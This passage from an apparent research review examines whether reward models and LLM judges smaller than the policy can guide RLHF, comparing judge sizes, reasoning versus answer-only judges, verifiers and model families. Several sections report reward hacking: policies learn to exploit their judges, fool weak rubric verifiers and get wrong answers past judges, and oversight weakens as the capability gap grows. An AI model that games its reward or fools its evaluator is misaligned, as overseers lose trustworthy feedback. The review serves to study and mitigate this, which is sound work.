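4. The gold evaluator compared stories from snapshots taken every 10 steps, over about 460 steps. The team turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4B policy and answer-only judges, the average rating of the best five snapshots was 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Results with reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, as the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

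Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all the combinations. For answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. By this formula, replacing a 4B judge with a 0.6B one would lower a policy's score by about 370 points, enough for it to lose roughly nine out of ten comparisons against a policy trained with the 4B judge. The formula was fitted to only 16 training runs and is typically off by about 50 points, so these estimates are rough.

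The highest-rated combination nevertheless paired an 8B policy with a smaller judge, a 4B answer-only model. It averaged 1645, slightly above the 4B policy with the 14B judge. The ratings measure how good the finished policy is, not how much it improved, and an 8B policy probably writes better stories to begin with. Still, a larger policy with a smaller judge can be a reasonable choice for a developer with limited memory.

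### Better at judging, worse at training

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
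| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The judge was smaller than the policy in three of these settings. The answer-only judge won in all three, although its lead in the setting with a 0.6B judge could be due to chance.

The largest lead came from the 8B policy with a 4B judge. This policy kept improving until step 450, near the end of the run, under the answer-only judge, but peaked around step 130 and then declined under the reasoning judge. Smaller policies peaked later under the same reasoning judge, the 4B policy around step 320 and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies near the end. This pattern is consistent with the concern that a stronger policy learns to exploit its judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues caution that their data do not show the cause. The size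 ratio cannot fully explain the difference between the two 8B runs, because the policy was twice the size of its judge in both.

More training also made one 4B reasoning judge more accurate, raising its agreement with the gold evaluator from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

### Limits of the creative-writing study

No people judged the policies' stories. The gold evaluator was trained on votes on human-written stories, so its scores may be less reliable for stories from a heavily trained policy. It was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the answer-only judges may have shared some of its biases.

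To check the gold evaluator's ranking, Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Eighty comparisons are too few to confirm or reject the ranking. All the stories came from 4B policies with 4B or 14B judges, so the check included no case where the judge was smaller than the policy.

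The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the study can't show that reasoning itself caused the problem. The team trained each policy only once per setting, and the intervals in the table don't include chance differences between training runs. Some of the highly rated writing was also repetitive. In one of the 4B runs with an answer-only judge, 94% of the best snapshot's stories began with the same line.

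However, according to Haosen Wang's summary, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies easily exploited judges that did not reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a gold judge, partly by writing answers that fooled it. A developer choosing a small judge should therefore test both reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

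### A 32B policy with much smaller reward models

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of sizes in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They trained several policies with PPO, using seven reward models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested the policies on 20 benchmarks covering chat, instruction-following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The next table shows how many points each reward model added to the average score of two Qwen2.5 policies.

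| Reward model | Gain for 7B policy | Gain for 32B policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork 27B (2024) | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| POLAR 1.8B | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| POLAR 7B | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The Skywork 8B reward model improved a policy four times its size, though by less than it improved the 7B policy. The 72B reward model, which was larger than both policies, also improved the larger policy by less. The larger policy started with higher scores and had less room to improve, which probably explains more of the difference than the reward model's relative size does.

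The POLAR models did best, but they received a good reference answer along with the prompt and the policy's answer. An ordinary reward model receives only the last two. Dou and colleagues first trained POLAR to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned it on answers that people had ranked. During RLHF, POLAR scores the policy's answer by how closely that answer matches the reference. Comparing an answer with a good example should be easier than judging it alone, so these results do not show that an ordinary 1.8B reward model could guide a 32B policy. But the reference answers do not fully explain the results, because fine-tuning the 32B policy directly on them raised its average by only 1.3 points.

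The two POLAR models predicted people's preferences with similar accuracy, but the 7B version trained better policies. With the 32B policy, it led by almost 2 points.

Dou and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models at both sizes, using the same ranked data but no reference answers and no extra pretraining. With an 8B InternLM3 policy that began at 56.5, the 1.8B reward model raised the average to 57.6, about a third of the gain from the 7B model, which raised it to 59.7. This is one of the cleanest tests of a small, ordinary reward model with a larger policy.

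### Do larger policies gain less?

An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found that larger policies gained less from RLHF. It used GLM models with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Its reward models learned from preference pairs and, for mathematics and code, from labels showing whether an answer was correct.

A larger reward model modestly improved the results of a 9B policy. The policy's average on five tests rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9B reward model and to 53.5 with a 32B one. When the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt instead of four, it averaged 53.0 with the 9B reward model and 53.6 with the 32B one. The smaller reward model clearly gave better results on AlignBench, a chat test. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted errors in the preference data. NVIDIA later found the opposite for chat, so the effect may depend on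 the data.

The researchers then kept the 32B reward model and varied the size of the policy. The average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% with a 9B policy to 1.9% with a 200B policy, so the reward model still helped a policy about six times its size. Gains also shrank as the policy grew when the researchers used a 200B reward model, so having too small a reward model cannot be the only reason for the decline. The larger policies may have had less room to improve, as with the Qwen policies.

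### One weak verifier and three policy sizes

Smaller gains do not necessarily mean more reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the hacking directly. For each medical or science question, a language model called the verifier received a list of criteria and marked which ones the policy's answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. After training, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifier's marks.

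Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and a 7B policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 14B and 32B policies, again using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 points in both cases, as it had with the 7B policy. The larger policies were no better at exploiting the verifier, and they also earned higher rewards from the three checkers. Gao and colleagues found a similar result with two policy sizes in 2022. The experiment compares policies of different sizes under the same weak verifier, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o-mini's size, so the verifier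 may not have been smaller than any of them.

In most of its mistakes, the verifier gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues say developers still use weak verifiers partly because the stronger verifier is substantially more expensive to run.

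A stronger verifier also can't make up for missing criteria. With the criteria, the three checkers preferred the answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B for 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate, and the criteria had mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

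A developer with only a weak verifier can still look for signs that training has gone too far. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers after seeing the criteria, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing them. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In training with the weak verifier, the likelihood stopped rising at about the time the checkers' scores peaked. For all three policy sizes, stopping there would have left the checkers' score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below if training had stopped when the weak verifier's own score was highest.

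### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question by training strong models on labels from weaker ones and measuring how much of the strong models' ability emerged. A strong model might reproduce the weaker model's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and outperform the weaker model. One of the tasks was reward modelling, in which a small model labelled preference pairs for a larger one.

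*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises the result as weak supervisors bringing out only part of a strong model's capability. This is only indirect evidence about RLHF, since the strong model in that task was a reward model learning from a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, a weak supervisor's errors could do more damage, because training favours the answers the supervisor overrates.

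Canale cites 2025 research in which oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger model grew. The closest test to RLHF is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and colleagues, who trained policies with a fixed judge weaker than the policy. Haosen Wang reports that making the judge even weaker caused hacking to begin sooner.

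This result may be due to the gap between judge and policy, or a weak judge may be easy for any policy to fool. Haosen Wang tried to separate these explanations by training small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics with different judges. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and training used no KL penalty.

In one comparison, the judge with the larger size advantage over its policy was fooled sooner. A 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy, which began to fool it after about 17 steps, compared with about 45 steps for a 7B judge that was 4.9 times the size of a different policy. Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less badly (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the size gap was weaker (−0.30), but with so few combinations, the difference between the two correlations could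 be due to chance.

Only one judge, a 0.6B Qwen3 model, was smaller than its policy, which had 1.5B parameters. The policy fooled it almost completely, and the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5%. A 1.5B judge did no better, with accuracy falling to 43%. However, the 0.6B judge could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, so it was nearly as capable as the policy.

### Size, training data and model family

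Most comparisons between small and large reward models vary more than the models' size. Haosen Wang's results for a 0.5B policy show how much the model family can matter. The middle column is the share of wrong answers that the policy learned to get past the judge, excluding the judge's initial errors. The policy's accuracy was 33% before training.

| Judge | Share fooled late in training | Policy accuracy after 150 steps |
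|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 21% |

The larger judge was harder to fool in every model family, but the 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen judge. None of these judges was trained as a reward model, so training on preference data might have narrowed the differences.

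Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to the quality of medical and science verifiers. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the three checkers on 90.4% of criteria, almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, at 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9%. It usually erred by giving undeserved credit, which a policy can easily exploit.

Specialised training can also matter more than size. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models for programming with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with them averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding tests, compared with 29.3 for a policy trained with a general Skywork 8B model. The gap between the general and specialised 8B models was about 9 points, while the gap between the specialised 8B and 1.7B models was 3.2. However, the Skywork model was better than the specialised 1.7B model at choosing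 the best of eight programs, scoring 41.2 against 38.2.

General reward models can improve in the same way. In the Skywork team's experiments, training with the team's newer 4B reward model produced better 7B and 8B policies than training with its older 27B one. Developers who want to save memory may therefore lose little by replacing an old, large reward model with a newer, smaller one. They would probably still do better with a larger reward model trained on the same new data.

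### Missing experiments

No published experiment varies the sizes of both the reward model and the policy over a wide range while holding the reward model's family, training data and recipe constant. The creative-writing study comes closest, but its policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and it used its smallest judge to train only a 4B policy. Hou and colleagues used a much larger policy, but no reward model smaller than 9B.

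Many studies cannot answer this question because they do not vary the size of the reward model relative to the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, covers policies with 1, 1.5, 2.8 and 3 billion parameters, but pairs each with a reward model of the same size. The reward models in the experiment by Coste and colleagues guided a policy about 32 times their size, but they only had to reproduce another reward model's preferences, which may be easier than learning what people prefer.

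The smallest open reward models have the least evidence behind them. Skywork's 0.6B and 1.7B models do well for their size on benchmarks, but the team didn't use any reward model smaller than 4B in its policy experiments. A useful test would train policies of 8B, 32B and larger with the whole Skywork series, repeat each run several times, and have people compare the results. Training would also need to continue after the policy's quality peaks, because a small reward model might work well for the first few hundred steps and fail later.
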